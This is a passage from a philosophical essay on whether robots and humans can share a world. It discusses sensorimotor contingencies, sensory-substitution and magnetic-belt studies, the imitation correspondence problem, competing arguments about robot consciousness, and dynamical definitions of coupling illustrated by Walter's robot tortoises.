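The researchers first sent random commands to Puppy's motors. The strongest link was from each motor to the angle of its own hip, with weaker links to the knees and feet. This pattern reflects how Puppy is built. Then they had it run with gaits optimised for speed or turning. The links became stronger, and their pattern changed. The pattern also differed between turning left and bounding to the right.

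An agent's body therefore limits which regularities it can encounter, and what the agent does with that body determines which of them it actually encounters. The same must be true of people. A pianist and someone who has never touched a piano have similar hands, but only the pianist has learned how the keys feel and sound under their fingers. Predicting how far a robot's functional Umwelt overlaps with ours would require knowing what the robot has been doing as well as how it is built.

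### Seeing through the skin

If perception depends on how signals change with movement, a person should be able to get something like vision through another sense. Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues began testing this in the 1960s with a device that turned a television camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. One version had 400 vibrators on the user's back.

In the earliest trials, which O'Regan and Noë summarise, the camera stood still and blind participants mostly failed to identify the objects in front of it. They succeeded once they could move the camera themselves. With practice they located the objects in the space around them instead of on their skin, though they could still feel an itch or a pain on the skin. A user who had trained with the vibrators on the back had no trouble when the researchers moved them to the forehead. Once, when the zoom changed without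 warning and enlarged the pattern on a trained user's back, he threw up his arms and jerked his head backwards, as if something were coming at him from the front.

Researchers disagree about how much using the device is like seeing. The picture was very coarse and had no colour. Users were disappointed to feel nothing when the researchers showed them pictures of people they loved. Bach-y-Rita took this as a sign that the device did not give true visual experience. O'Regan and Noë suggest that it did, but that the users had formed their attachments without vision and so had no feelings tied to how anyone looked. They count the users as seeing to some degree, as a colour-blind or one-eyed person does. Others have compared the skill to reading, in which a person gets information about things from marks without experiencing the things.

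The disappointment fits either interpretation. The zoom incident is harder to explain as reading, since readers don't duck when a word is enlarged, but it is one anecdote about one user. The trials are better evidence for a more modest claim, that a sighted experimenter and a blind participant could agree about what was on the table although one used his eyes and the other the skin of his back.

### A belt that points north

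Devices like Bach-y-Rita's replace a sense that most people have. In *Beyond sensory substitution*, Saskia Nagel and colleagues tried to create new sensorimotor regularities, and with them a new quality of experience. Their belt vibrates on whichever side of the waist faces magnetic north, so the vibration moves round the body as the wearer turns. No one has reliably shown that people have a natural sense of magnetic north.

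König, Schumann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, followed nine people who wore a later version of the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks. Five others wore no belt. Both groups did the same outdoor activities for about an hour and a half a day. The researchers recorded the participants' sleep, scanned their brains, tested their navigation and asked them every week how they experienced space.

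According to an earlier analysis of the interviews, eight of the nine wearers reported a new sense of space. They said that places and objects had acquired a direction, and that they were more aware of the location of things they couldn't see. "Space is getting wider and deeper," one wrote in the sixth week. They did not say that they perceived a magnetic field. On a five-point scale, the wearers' ratings of how well they grasped spatial relations rose by 0.11 points a week, or about two-thirds of a point between the first week and the last. The control group's ratings hardly rose.

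The other measurements give this less support than one might hope:

- In the navigation test, participants followed a winding route while memorising numbers, and then had to find their own way back to the start. Neither the belt nor the training made a significant difference.
- The wearers had more REM sleep (the stage in which most vivid dreaming occurs) on the first night of training, which the researchers had predicted as a sign that they were learning a skill. The researchers had also predicted an increase in a type of brain wave called sigma, but it decreased.
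- Some brain regions responded differently after the training. But in the regions the researchers had chosen in advance, a comparison of the two groups before and after training found no significant difference in how they had changed.

The study also had few participants, and the researchers had picked people who were highly motivated and good at introspection. The control group wore no belt, not even one that vibrated at random, so the wearers may partly have reported what they expected to feel. The estimate for the five controls runs from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.14 points a week, so their grasp of space could have improved as much as the wearers' did. The interviews are still good evidence that wearing the belt changed how some people experienced their surroundings, but weak evidence that this was because they had mastered a new sensorimotor regularity.

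The wearers still shared a world with other people. Someone wearing the belt could walk to the university with a friend, and each could see what the other was looking at. One wearer felt the vibration as a pointer towards the university or the desk at home, and a friend with a map could have checked the direction. Wearers could also describe the change to researchers in ordinary words. So one person's phenomenal world can apparently gain a feature that other people's worlds lack without becoming inaccessible to those people.

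This gives the argument from other species limited support. The belt added one signal to a complete human body with a lifetime of human experience. A robot's body differs from ours in nearly every respect, and the robot starts with only its artificial sensors. The belt can't show how many such differences two agents could have and still share a world.

### Opening a jar with a different hand

One way to measure what different bodies have in common is to have one copy the other. *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition* points out that the same command to motors or muscles won't produce the same grasp in an arm with a different shape. A robot that imitates a person therefore has to work out which of its own actions corresponds to what the person did. Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn, who study imitation in animals and machines, call this the correspondence problem.

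In their formulation, the imitator observes a model's series of actions, bodily states and effects on the surroundings. The imitator then has to find actions of its own that take it through a corresponding series, perhaps from a different starting position. Whether the two series correspond depends on which differences one decides to measure.

Suppose a woman opens a jar whose lid comes off after a 270° turn. She twists it 90° three times, regripping between twists. A robot opens the same kind of jar, held in a clamp. It has one arm, with longer segments than hers, and a gripper with two flat fingers. The fingers are smooth and slip, so the lid turns only 60° for every 90° the gripper turns.

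| Match by | What the robot copies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | The angles of her shoulder, elbow and wrist | The gripper closes on air, because the longer arm carries it past the jar |
| State | The position of her hand on the lid during each of the three twists | The lid turns 180° and stays on |
| Effect | The lid's turning 270° and coming off | The jar is open after the gripper has turned 405° in all |

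The robot could get the same effect in other ways, for instance by gripping the lid and having the clamp turn the jar.

The right kind of match depends on the purpose. A dance teacher wants the pupil to copy the movement, whereas someone making lunch wants the jar open. Matching by effect also requires knowing which effects matter. Hitting the jar with a hammer would also remove the lid, but the woman presumably wanted the jar in one piece, and the robot can't tell that from the lid's position. To choose well, an imitator needs some idea of what the person it is copying is trying to do.

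Effects are often the easiest thing for very different bodies to share, because they occur in the surroundings rather than in either body. But an agent can produce an effect without being able to detect it. Roberto and a gardener with a scythe can both leave the grass short, but none of the sensors Soma and Herstad list for the mower responds to the length of the grass, so the short lawn is part of only the gardener's functional Umwelt. To learn from the effects of human actions, a robot must at least be able to detect them.

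### Robots that learn from human video

Engineers now run into the correspondence problem when they train vision-language-action models, programs that take camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produce motor commands for a robot. These models learn from recordings of robots at work, which are expensive to make. Videos from cameras that people wear while they cook or tidy up are far easier to collect, but they show hands instead of grippers and contain no motor commands.

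*PhysBrain* (2025) calls this difficulty the "embodiment mismatch". Its software converts the videos into structured descriptions instead of copying the hands directly, and checks the descriptions against the footage. A model trains first on these descriptions and then on data from a robot. The researchers report that the model then needs less robot data and succeeds more often at robot tasks. *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) extends the method by turning videos into questions and answers about what is in a scene, how things move, how a person carries out an action and how far away things are.

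Whether the jar's lid has come loose, for example, has the same answer for a hand and a gripper, so the model can learn to answer it from human video. It can't learn from the video how far this particular gripper has to turn, so it still needs the robot data. O'Regan and Noë drew a similar distinction between regularities that depend on the object and regularities that depend on the perceiver's own equipment.

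Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in a 2025 paper connected with the company Physical Intelligence, describe the same kind of transfer emerging in vision-language-action models. *EgoLAP* (2026), which cites that paper, also learns from first-person human video and uses verbal reasoning about actions to make the transfer.

If human video improves a robot's performance, some of the same facts must matter to both human and robot actions, such as that lids unscrew and cups spill when tipped. This is an overlap between functional Umwelten, and engineers can measure it by comparing how often robots succeed with and without the human data. The comparison doesn't show whether the robot has a phenomenal world, or whether that world would be like ours. The videos record what a person's hands did to the cup, so they would be just as useful for training if the person had no feeling in their fingertips.

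## Whether a robot has a phenomenal world at all

If a robot experiences nothing, it has no phenomenal world for a person to share, whatever its body is like. The first premise of the argument from difference mentions internal processes as well as bodies, and several philosophers and cognitive scientists think a robot's internal processes are the wrong kind to produce experience. Most of them think only living things have experiences. They disagree about which feature of life matters, and the strength of the replies depends on which one they choose.

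### Loops and subjects

Emmeche starts from two opposite intuitions. Some people reason that if a creature as simple as a tick has an Umwelt, a robot may have one too. Their argument runs:

1. An experienced Umwelt requires only a functional cycle of sensing and acting.
2. Simple robots, such as Walter's tortoise Elmer, have functional cycles.
3. So simple robots have an experienced Umwelt.

Others accept that Elmer's light cell and motors form a loop, but argue that a loop supports experience only in something that is already an active subject, and that only living organisms are subjects.

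One objection is that "already an active subject" just restates the conclusion. Emmeche grants that this is fair in a sense, but he replies that the objection rests on the assumption that we can rationally study only what an outside observer can test for, which may be false of experience. He also argues that the first premise would cover far too much. In the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines, weighted arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The governor responds to speed and changes it, so by the first premise there should be something it is like to be a governor.

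The governor is a good reason to reject the premise as it stands, but it doesn't show that experience requires life. Someone who believes in robot experience could instead require a more complicated loop, perhaps with a memory and a model of the robot's own body.

Emmeche's argument about evidence is more persuasive. Nobody can observe a dog's experience directly, but dogs resemble us, and the common evolutionary origin of their brains and ours supports the comparison. A robot has no such kinship with us. We therefore have less reason to attribute experience to a robot than to a dog, however well the robot behaves, although this doesn't show that the robot has none.

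Emmeche also makes a bolder claim, which he calls unproven and perhaps unverifiable, that experience helps to organise an animal's movements. If so, a robot without an experienced Umwelt would be only partly situated in its surroundings. It could avoid obstacles but would never move with the full grace and autonomy of the higher animals. In 2001 he wrote that no machine had even a tiny part of a person's grace at catching a ball on a tennis court. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported a robot arm that won nearly half its table-tennis matches against people. Table tennis is one narrow skill, but if robots keep improving, his supporters will have to say either that graceful movement doesn't need experience or that the robots have experience.

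### Organisms and assembled machines

Ziemke and Sharkey look for the difference between organisms and machines in how each comes to exist. They begin with von Uexküll's comparison of a pocket watch and a newt. A watchmaker makes the springs, cogs and hands and then fits them together, whereas a newt starts as a single cell and forms its organs as it grows. Von Uexküll added that a machine follows rules people built into it and can't change those rules or repair itself.

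Some robots no longer fit this description. Ziemke and Sharkey discuss an experiment by Husbands and colleagues in which a robot had to approach a white paper triangle on a wall and avoid rectangles. The robot's rule for telling the shapes apart evolved instead of being written by an engineer. A computer program selected the more successful controllers, copied them with small changes and repeated this over many generations. It also varied which parts of the camera image the controllers used. The evolved controllers often relied on only two pixels, and the researchers found it hard to work out how they operated.

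Ziemke and Sharkey still deny that the triangle means anything to the robot. They compare a female cricket, which moves towards a male's song, with a robot that researchers built to do the same. The cricket's response contributes to its life and to its species' reproduction. The robot isn't looking for a mate, and only the researchers care whether it reaches the sound.

To explain the difference they use autopoiesis, the continuous production by a living system of the parts and boundary that make it up. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term. A cell makes its own membrane and enzymes, and these keep the cell going so that it can make more of them. A thermostat also keeps something constant, but only a temperature. An autopoietic system keeps its own organisation constant, meaning the relations between parts that make it the kind of thing it is. Maturana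 and Varela call robots and cars allopoietic, because processes outside the machine produce its parts. The argument can be put like this:

1. Things can matter to a system itself only if it has a task of its own.
2. Only a self-producing system has a task of its own, which is to go on living.
3. Robots don't produce themselves.
4. So nothing matters to a robot itself.

The argument has no premise about experience. To conclude that a robot has no phenomenal world, one must add that only a system to which some things matter can experience anything. This premise is plausible for animals but not obvious. Someone lying awake can see the ceiling without caring about it, so a defender of the premise must explain why a creature that cared about nothing could not see it too.

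Ziemke and Sharkey also argue that engineers can't put autonomy into a system from outside, because an animal's growth only preserves the autonomy that its first cell already had. But the first cells on Earth presumably formed from chemicals that had no autonomy, so a system must be able to acquire it. Ziemke thinks that artificial minds are possible and that creating an artificial autopoietic system would be the more natural way to make one, though he expects the result to be very unlike a human being. His argument therefore applies to robots that people assemble from lifeless parts and program, but not to everything that people could make.

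### Six kinds of embodiment

Researchers who say that a mind needs a body don't all mean a living body. In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, Ziemke (2003) distinguishes six notions of embodiment, adding social embodiment to the five he had listed earlier.

| Kind of embodiment | What it requires | Does a robot have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | The agent and its environment can each change the other's state | Yes, but so does a granite outcrop that the wind wears away and that deflects the wind |
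| Historical | The agent's fit with its environment comes from a history of interaction | Only if it has learned or evolved through such interaction |
| Physical | A physical body | Yes, but so does a chair |
| Organismoid | A body with a form and senses somewhat like an organism's | Some do, such as a cricket robot with microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears |
| Organismic | A living, self-producing body | None so far |
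| Social | Postures, gestures and expressions that arise in social interaction and affect how the agent understands it | Ziemke leaves this open |

A robot vacuum that has learned the layout of a flat meets the requirements for structural coupling, historical embodiment and physical embodiment. A humanoid that learns from people could also have organismoid embodiment. Organismic embodiment is the only kind on the list that all animals have but no robot has yet.

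However, Ziemke concedes that equating mind with life partly avoids the question of what makes the minds of people and other higher animals interesting. It would also give an oak tree a mind. Emmeche, following von Uexküll's son Thure, denies that single-celled organisms have a genuine Umwelt, because they lack a nervous system. If Emmeche is right, being alive isn't enough for experience, and a robot might have whatever else is needed without being alive.

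### What life is supposed to add

Fuchs (2022), in *Understanding Sophia?*, suggests that feeling connects life with experience. Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, makes eye contact and can display about sixty emotional signals. Fuchs argues that if Sophia says something makes her happy, there is nobody who feels that happiness.

Fuchs argues from biology. An animal's body keeps its temperature, water, energy and other conditions within narrow limits, and the animal dies if they stay outside those limits for long. Hunger, thirst, pain and pleasure reflect how the body is doing and drive the animal to act. Fuchs takes these feelings to be the most basic form of experience, on which perception and thought depend. A robot can become defective, but it has no metabolism and is not alive. Fuchs thus adds a premise to Ziemke and Sharkey's argument, that all experience grows out of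 the feeling of being alive.

Fuchs argues that a robot can't become self-aware by having a model of its own body. He mentions a four-legged robot by the roboticist Josh Bongard, which used such a model to work out a new way of walking after it lost part of a leg. To be aware of itself through the model, he says, the robot would have to recognise it as a model of itself, which already requires self-awareness.

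Fuchs also argues that people don't normally infer from a friend's behaviour that the friend has a mind. They take it for granted, because both of them were born and grew up, need food and sleep, and will die. He calls this common form of life "conviviality", and extends it to animals whose expressions of feeling are similar enough to ours. This gives a rival explanation of how Lorenz understood his jackdaw. The argument from other species attributes their communication to a common environment. If it also depended on a common form of life, such as both feeling hunger, then a person and a robot in the same room would share only part of what Lorenz and the bird shared.

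In *Could a Robot be Conscious?*, Gabriel treats consciousness as a feature of the whole relationship between an animal and its environment. On his account, seeing St Peter's Basilica involves the building, the viewer's eyes and brain, and the viewer's place in the same surroundings. His argument that a robot could not stand in this relationship depends on what the word "consciousness" refers to.

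Gabriel argues that people have always used "consciousness" for something that occurs in animals and has biological prerequisites, even if nobody yet knows exactly what they are. He calls this view biological externalism. The word "water" works the same way, since Aristotle was talking about H₂O even though he knew no modern chemistry. If Gabriel is right, a robot made entirely of inanimate matter could not be conscious, just as a clear, drinkable liquid with no H₂O in it would not be water. A robot run by brain tissue grown in a laboratory would meet the biological requirement, but Gabriel thinks such a robot is impossible because nobody has found conscious neural tissue outside an organism.

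Critics can say that this makes experience biological by definition. Chemists learned that water is H₂O by analysing it, but nobody has done a comparable analysis of consciousness, and Gabriel himself says that we are "astronomically far away" from knowing its necessary and sufficient conditions. All known cases of consciousness occur in living things, but that doesn't show that consciousness requires life. Everything that could play chess was also alive until the twentieth century, when people built machines with no metabolism that could play it. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like water, which we identify by its composition, or chess, which we identify by what the players do.

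The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism in a 2025 article. He doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and thinks it more likely that consciousness depends on properties of living systems. The same program can run on many computers, but Seth argues that what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from what it is made of. Neurons have to keep themselves alive while they signal, and much of what the brain does is regulate the body. He adds that a brain's material may be part of how it works. He treats this as a reason to doubt that machines can be conscious, not as proof that conscious machines are impossible.

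### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in linking what a system senses, its other internal states and what it does. On this view the material doesn't matter as long as it can play the role. Gabriel accepts that different species have consciousness in different physical structures, but he denies that this shows inanimate matter could have it too.

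The philosopher David Chalmers gave a well-known argument that experience does not require living neurons. In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces the neurons in a woman's brain one at a time with tiny silicon chips, each of which sends exactly the signals that the old neuron would have sent. Her behaviour never changes, because the rest of her brain keeps receiving the same signals. At the end she has a silicon brain and still says that tomatoes look red. If experience requires living neurons, hers must have faded or stopped during the replacement, while she kept saying that nothing was different. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone could think so clearly and be so wrong about her own experience.

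Seth's premise suggests that a chip able to do everything a neuron does indefinitely might have to be alive, since neurons also respond to hormones, repair themselves and change with the state of the body. In that case, the woman would not have ended up with a lifeless brain. The thought experiment supports functionalism only if a few of the neuron's activities matter and a chip could copy those, as functionalists think. They can grant that a simulated storm makes nothing wet but argue that consciousness is more like chess, since a simulated game of chess is still a game of chess.

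Ziemke considers a related case in which a family buys a robot that looks like a child. It learns the names of their dog and their furniture, picks up phrases from the neighbours' children and perhaps goes to school, until its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Ziemke denies that the robot's words mean anything to it, though he admits that this seems counterintuitive. He relies partly on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to produce good written answers to Chinese questions. The man understands neither the questions nor his answers, and Searle argues that a computer is in the same position.

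The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that the man is only one component and understanding can belong to the whole system. Fuchs objects that Dennett merely defines understanding as competent performance, whereas a person who understands a request for a hammer also feels that the words and the situation are familiar. So each side accuses the other of settling the question by definition, and both are partly right. Functionalists haven't agreed on which functional role produces experience, and if they describe it too loosely, they have to attribute experience to Watt's governor or, as Gabriel suggests, a beach.

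### Robots that have something to lose

Engineers could reply to Fuchs that if feeling comes from keeping a vulnerable body within safe limits, they could build a robot that has to do this. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, the neuroscientist whose account of feeling Fuchs relies on, proposed making robots from soft materials with sensors throughout. These robots would have to regulate their own internal conditions, and Man and Damasio suggested that they might come to have an equivalent of feeling.

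Damasio is also a co-author of *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, which describes such agents in terms of reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the consequences of its actions. An agent is mortal if it can enter a terminal state, in which nothing it does has any effect and nobody resets it. Its integrity is its ability to avoid such states. A predicted rise or fall in integrity gives a situation positive or negative valence, and a predicted fall that the agent can't immediately correct produces stress.

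To stay out of terminal states for as long as possible, the agent tries to keep its options open. The paper measures this by empowerment, which in its usual form is

$$E=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action and $S'$ is the state that follows. $I(A;S')$ is the number of bits the action gives about that state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. A robot that can reliably reach any of four squares has an empowerment of $\log_2 4=2$ bits. If a jammed wheel limits it to two squares, its empowerment is 1 bit. If its battery is flat, it stays where it is whatever command its controller sends, so its empowerment is 0.

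The same paper cites simulated agents with a related drive, which explore freely while they have energy and go straight to food when it runs low. It argues that vulnerable agents would adapt better to new situations and might come to care for others. It does not claim that anyone has built an agent that feels.

Fuchs would say that nothing is at stake for a simulated agent, because its death is only a state in a program. A physical robot whose joints wear out comes closer to having something at stake, but like a thermostat, it only keeps certain quantities within limits. It doesn't continuously produce its own parts as a cell does.

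But Fuchs's explanation of feeling seems to require only regulation. Hunger is useful because it makes an animal eat before its reserves run out, and such a warning would be just as useful to a creature that couldn't grow new cells. If metabolism is also essential, Fuchs needs another reason why. Neither he nor the engineers can rely on the usefulness of feeling alone, because natural selection, as Emmeche points out in a note, "cannot 'see' the pains of an animal". An animal that pulled its foot out of a fire without feeling anything would survive just as well. A robot could also return to its charger without feeling anything, so showing that it regulates itself doesn't settle whether regulation feels like anything to it.

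### Why humanlike behaviour is weak evidence

We may not be able to avoid these theories by watching what robots do. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) argue that behaviour can be good evidence of consciousness in some beings and poor evidence in others, depending on how they came to behave that way.

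Schwitzgebel and Pober begin with aliens. Even if creatures capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation have evolved independently only once in every billion galaxies, at least a thousand such groups would have existed in the galaxies that now make up the observable universe. If only humans and a few others were conscious, we would be inexplicably lucky, much as if we happened to live at the exact centre of the universe. They conclude that if an alien stepped out of a spaceship and greeted us, we should assume by default that it was conscious. Their argument doesn't rely on Emmeche's point about common ancestry, which wouldn't apply to aliens, or on any particular theory of consciousness.

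Designers build a social robot to greet people because people who feel friendly greet one another, and they want customers to respond as if the robot felt friendly too. That explains the greeting whether or not the robot feels anything. Schwitzgebel and Pober call such a machine a consciousness mimic, and think the right default attitude towards it is scepticism or uncertainty.

Imitating something might sometimes require actually doing it or having it. A machine can't reliably imitate a person who gets sums right without doing arithmetic itself, but it can imitate a laugh without being amused, as a parrot can. Nobody knows whether perfectly imitating a conscious person would be more like the arithmetic, and so require consciousness, or more like the laugh.

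The argument about aliens also doesn't apply to robots with very simple behaviour. A lawnmower that turns away from a tree isn't imitating anyone, and neither is the robot that evolved to find a paper triangle, but that doesn't make either of them likely to be conscious. A robot that speaks through a language model is a clearer case of mimicry, because the model learned from human writing and would probably produce sentences about its feelings whether or not it had any.

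### Consequences for sharing a world

The table compares three positions on the five senses of sharing a world. The right-hand column covers the view that feeling requires self-regulation, but that a robot made of lifeless parts could regulate itself in the right way.

| What the person and the robot might share | Only living things have experiences | The right functional organisation is enough | The right kind of self-regulation is enough |
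|---|---|---|---|
| Physical surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affordances | Yes, as possible actions, but none of them matters to the robot | Yes, where their bodies allow the same actions | Yes, and some may matter to the robot, such as reaching a charger |
| Similarity structure | The robot's responses can match ours, but nothing looks alike to it | Yes, and the robot may experience the similarities | The robot's responses can match ours, but it may not experience the similarities |
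| Felt qualities | None, because the robot has none | Possibly, if the robot's organisation is enough like ours | Perhaps something like hunger or relief, but not necessarily colours |
| Joint attention | Only in the functional sense | Yes, if each keeps track of the other's attention in the right way | Possibly, but regulating its own body doesn't make a robot responsive to another's attention |

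Functionalism doesn't guarantee that robots and humans share a phenomenal world. If experience depends on functional organisation, a robot organised very differently from a person would probably have different experiences, or none. Functionalists would still expect some overlap between our experienced world and that of many robots.

Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument affects only what we can conclude about felt qualities and about joint attention between two experiencing subjects. We can't use it to decide which column is right. If a robot follows a child's gaze to a kite and says how beautiful it is, that is good evidence that the robot has located the kite but weak evidence that it finds anything beautiful.

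## Physical coupling through a common environment

The argument from other species does not depend on whether robots have experiences. Its last two premises are that a common environment makes communication between species possible, and that robots can couple to that environment too. To test these premises, we need a more precise definition of coupling, because almost everything in a room affects almost everything else a little.

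### What coupling is

Let $x$ be the state of one system and $y$ the state of another. The two systems are coupled if

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{dy}{dt}=g(y,x)$$

where $dx/dt$ is the rate at which $x$ changes, and each rule really depends on the other system's state. A heater with a thermostat is coupled to the room it stands in, since the room's temperature affects when the heater comes on and the heater changes the temperature. A sundial isn't coupled to the sun, because the sun moves the shadow but the shadow does nothing to the sun.

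Systems can also behave alike without being coupled. Two solar-powered garden lamps on opposite sides of a street both come on at dusk, but if someone smashes one, the other still comes on. Disturbing one system and watching the other is therefore a better test of coupling than checking whether they behave alike.

In *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, Beer (1995) treats an agent and its environment as two coupled systems that jointly produce the agent's behavior. The agent fits its environment if the two, as they change together, satisfy a given constraint. For a robot vacuum in a flat, the constraint might be that the battery never runs out away from the charger. Whether the robot satisfies it depends as much on the length of the hallway as on the robot's program.

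Forces or information can link an agent to its environment. *The dynamics of perception and action* describes tasks that involve both, such as bouncing a ball on a racquet. The racquet pushes the ball, and the player uses the sight and feel of the ball to time the next stroke. Both links are physical coupling, because light and sound are also physical.

### Structural coupling

The biologists Maturana and Varela introduced the concept of autopoiesis and the term "structural coupling", which applies to systems that change lastingly as they interact. Maturana (1978), in *Cognition*, starts from the claim that an outside event can trigger a change in a system but can't specify what the change will be. The same push of a finger rings a doorbell, calls a lift and does nothing to a brick, because each is built differently.

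Maturana calls an event that changes a system a perturbation if the system remains the same kind of thing, and a destructive interaction if it doesn't. Raising a bicycle's saddle is a perturbation, while driving a lorry over the bicycle is a destructive interaction. Each change alters what later events can do to the system. A long series of perturbations therefore selects one path among the many that the system's structure allows, and if the system survives, it ends up fitting its surroundings. Maturana and Varela define structural coupling in terms of "recurrent interactions leading to the structural congruence between two (or more) systems", as quoted on the glossary page *Structural coupling*, which gives a horse and its rider as an example.

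Maturana's account covers any system whose structure can change while it remains the same kind of thing, so it could include a robot that learns. Living systems differ in that they can change only in ways that let them keep producing themselves, and an organism that loses its fit with its surroundings dies.

Two such systems can also perturb each other, so that each selects the other's path and the two come to coordinate what they do. Maturana calls this reciprocal structural coupling. Lorenz and his jackdaw are a plausible example. The bird's calls made him bring food, and the food presumably made the bird more likely to call again.

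*Bittorio revisited* (2019) studies structural coupling in a world small enough to describe completely. The Game of Life is a grid of squares that are live or dead, and each square's next state depends on its neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live squares that moves diagonally across the grid. A stray live square nearby may leave the glider intact or break it up, depending on the square's position and the glider's stage in its cycle. For small enough grids, the analysis maps how the glider and its environment respond to each other, and derives every "life" a glider could have there.

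Maturana's view of perception would be a problem for anyone who relies on a common environment. He imagines a pilot who lands an aircraft in zero visibility by keeping the dials within certain limits. When his friends praise the landing, the pilot could reply that he didn't land anything and only kept the dials within those limits. Maturana thinks a nervous system is in the same position, and that flights and landings exist only for an outside observer. He also distinguishes a system's medium, which is whatever the system can encounter, from its environment, which is what an observer sees around it. This is close to von Uexküll's distinction between an Umwelt and the surroundings.

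But the pilot's skill with the dials is useful only because they are connected to an aircraft and there is a runway under it. If someone had parked a fuel lorry on the runway, the dials might have read the same until the crash. Even if "landing" is an observer's description, the runway affects the pilot whether or not anyone describes it, and coupling through a common environment requires only that the environment affect those in it in this way.

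### Embodiment as mutual perturbation

Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *On Bots and Bacteria*, turned structural coupling into a definition of embodiment. A system $X$ is embodied in an environment $E$ if, at every time when both exist:

- some of $E$'s possible states can perturb the state of $X$, and
- some of $X$'s possible states can perturb the state of $E$.

The definition doesn't require $X$ to experience anything, to be alive or even to be made of matter.

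The researchers took their model from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which finds food although its receptors can't detect direction. It has in effect only two actions, swimming smoothly and tumbling to a random new heading. Chemical processes inside the cell promote tumbling, and contact with nutrients inhibits these processes, so the bacterium swims for longer when conditions are improving. Its receptors also adjust to high concentrations, which brings the tumbling back. The method works across concentrations that vary by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

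Quick and colleagues then began writing a program called Phenomorph that was meant to relate to web pages as *E. coli* relates to its surroundings. The user chose keywords to serve as nutrients. A page containing them stimulated the program and made it more likely to "run" than to "tumble", both of which it did by following links. At the time of the paper, Phenomorph responded to differences between pages but couldn't yet navigate towards the keywords as a bacterium does towards food.

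The cognitive scientist Alexander Riegler objected that the definition excludes almost nothing. Ziemke quotes his remark that "every system is in one sense or another structurally coupled with its environment". Quick and colleagues accept that meeting the definition doesn't guarantee interesting interaction. They propose measuring degrees of embodiment instead, for example by how much the channels between a system and its environment can carry, or by how complex their interaction is. A robot with cameras and arms would score far above a rock on such a measure.

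Riegler's objection is a good one if embodiment is supposed to explain minds, and narrower notions of embodiment, such as having a living body, are attempts to answer it. The objection is weaker against the argument from other species. On this definition, robots can couple to our environment, but a granite outcrop can too, so coupling alone doesn't show that robots can communicate. Whether they can must depend on the kind of coupling.

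### Two agents with an environment between them

A person and a robot rarely act on each other directly. The person speaks and the air moves, or the robot shifts a chair and the person finds it in the way. Write $x$ for the state of one agent, $y$ for the other and $e$ for the environment:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x,e)\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=g(y,e)\qquad \frac{de}{dt}=h(e,x,y)$$

The rule for $y$ doesn't contain $x$, and the rule for $x$ doesn't contain $y$. But $x$ can still affect $y$ in two steps. Suppose $x$ changes by a small amount $\Delta x$ and stays there. After a short time $\Delta t$, the environment differs from what it would have been, and after another $\Delta t$ so does $y$, by roughly

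$$\Delta y\approx\frac{\partial g}{\partial e}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\cdot\Delta x\cdot(\Delta t)^2$$

The factor $\partial h/\partial x$ measures how strongly the first agent affects the environment, and $\partial g/\partial e$ how strongly the environment affects the second agent.

The room with the heater now also has an extractor fan with its own thermostat. If the heater's output rises by 500 watts, the room warms by an extra 0.2 degrees a minute, so after five minutes it is one degree warmer than it would have been. If the fan's controller increases its speed by 10 revolutions per minute, every minute, for each extra degree, then five minutes later the fan is turning about 50 revolutions per minute faster. The fan draws in cold air, the room cools and the heater increases its output. Neither machine has a sensor for the other, and they may not have been designed to work together.

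In terms of the functional Umwelt, one agent affects another only by changing something that the other can detect or that acts on its body. A robot's lidar fills a room with infrared pulses, but people can't see them, so the pulses don't couple the robot to anyone. The noise of its motors can couple it to people because they can hear it.

Two agents can be physically coupled without detecting the same things. When a gardener leaves a chair on the lawn, the robot mower Roberto bumps into it and turns away. Roberto also affects the gardener, who leaves the scythe in the shed because the mower has shortened the grass, even though Roberto has no sensor for grass length. Physical coupling therefore requires less overlap in what the agents detect than joint attention, in which both must pick out the same object.

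If neither $x$ nor $y$ affects $e$, the environment can still drive both agents without coupling them, as dusk drives the two garden lamps. Steels (1998), in *Structural coupling of cognitive memories through adaptive language games*, uses "coupled" more loosely. He calls agents' memories "weakly coupled" when the agents simply live in the same environment, because they meet the same sorts of objects and so generalise in similar ways. Either agent could have formed the same memories if the other had never existed. The similarity between their memories may help them communicate later, but it doesn't mean that they have affected each other.

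### Two tortoises in the dark

W. Grey Walter observed this kind of coupling in his robot tortoises, which each had one light cell and one touch contact. He fitted each with a headlamp and released two of them together in the dark. LibreTexts' *Robotic Moments in Social Environment* quotes his description of what happened.

A tortoise's lamp went out when the tortoise was attracted to a light. When two tortoises had their lamps on, each detected the other's lamp and started towards it, which turned off its own. Neither then had a light to approach, so both went back to searching and their lamps came on again. Walter described the result as "a stately circulating movement of minuet-like character". When the two touched, they became obstacles to each other and backed away, and then the attraction began again.

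In the three equations, $x$ and $y$ include each tortoise's position, heading and lamp, and $e$ is the light in the room. Each tortoise changes the light, which steers the other. Both machines were designed to approach a light, but not to circle each other.

Walter called this the formation of a "cooperative and a competitive society", which seems too generous. Social coupling requires each participant to adjust to the other as an agent, and neither machine did, because a tortoise could not tell another tortoise from a lamp on a stick. His description also comes from a photographic record of one such encounter, so it is better evidence that the pattern can occur than of how often it does.

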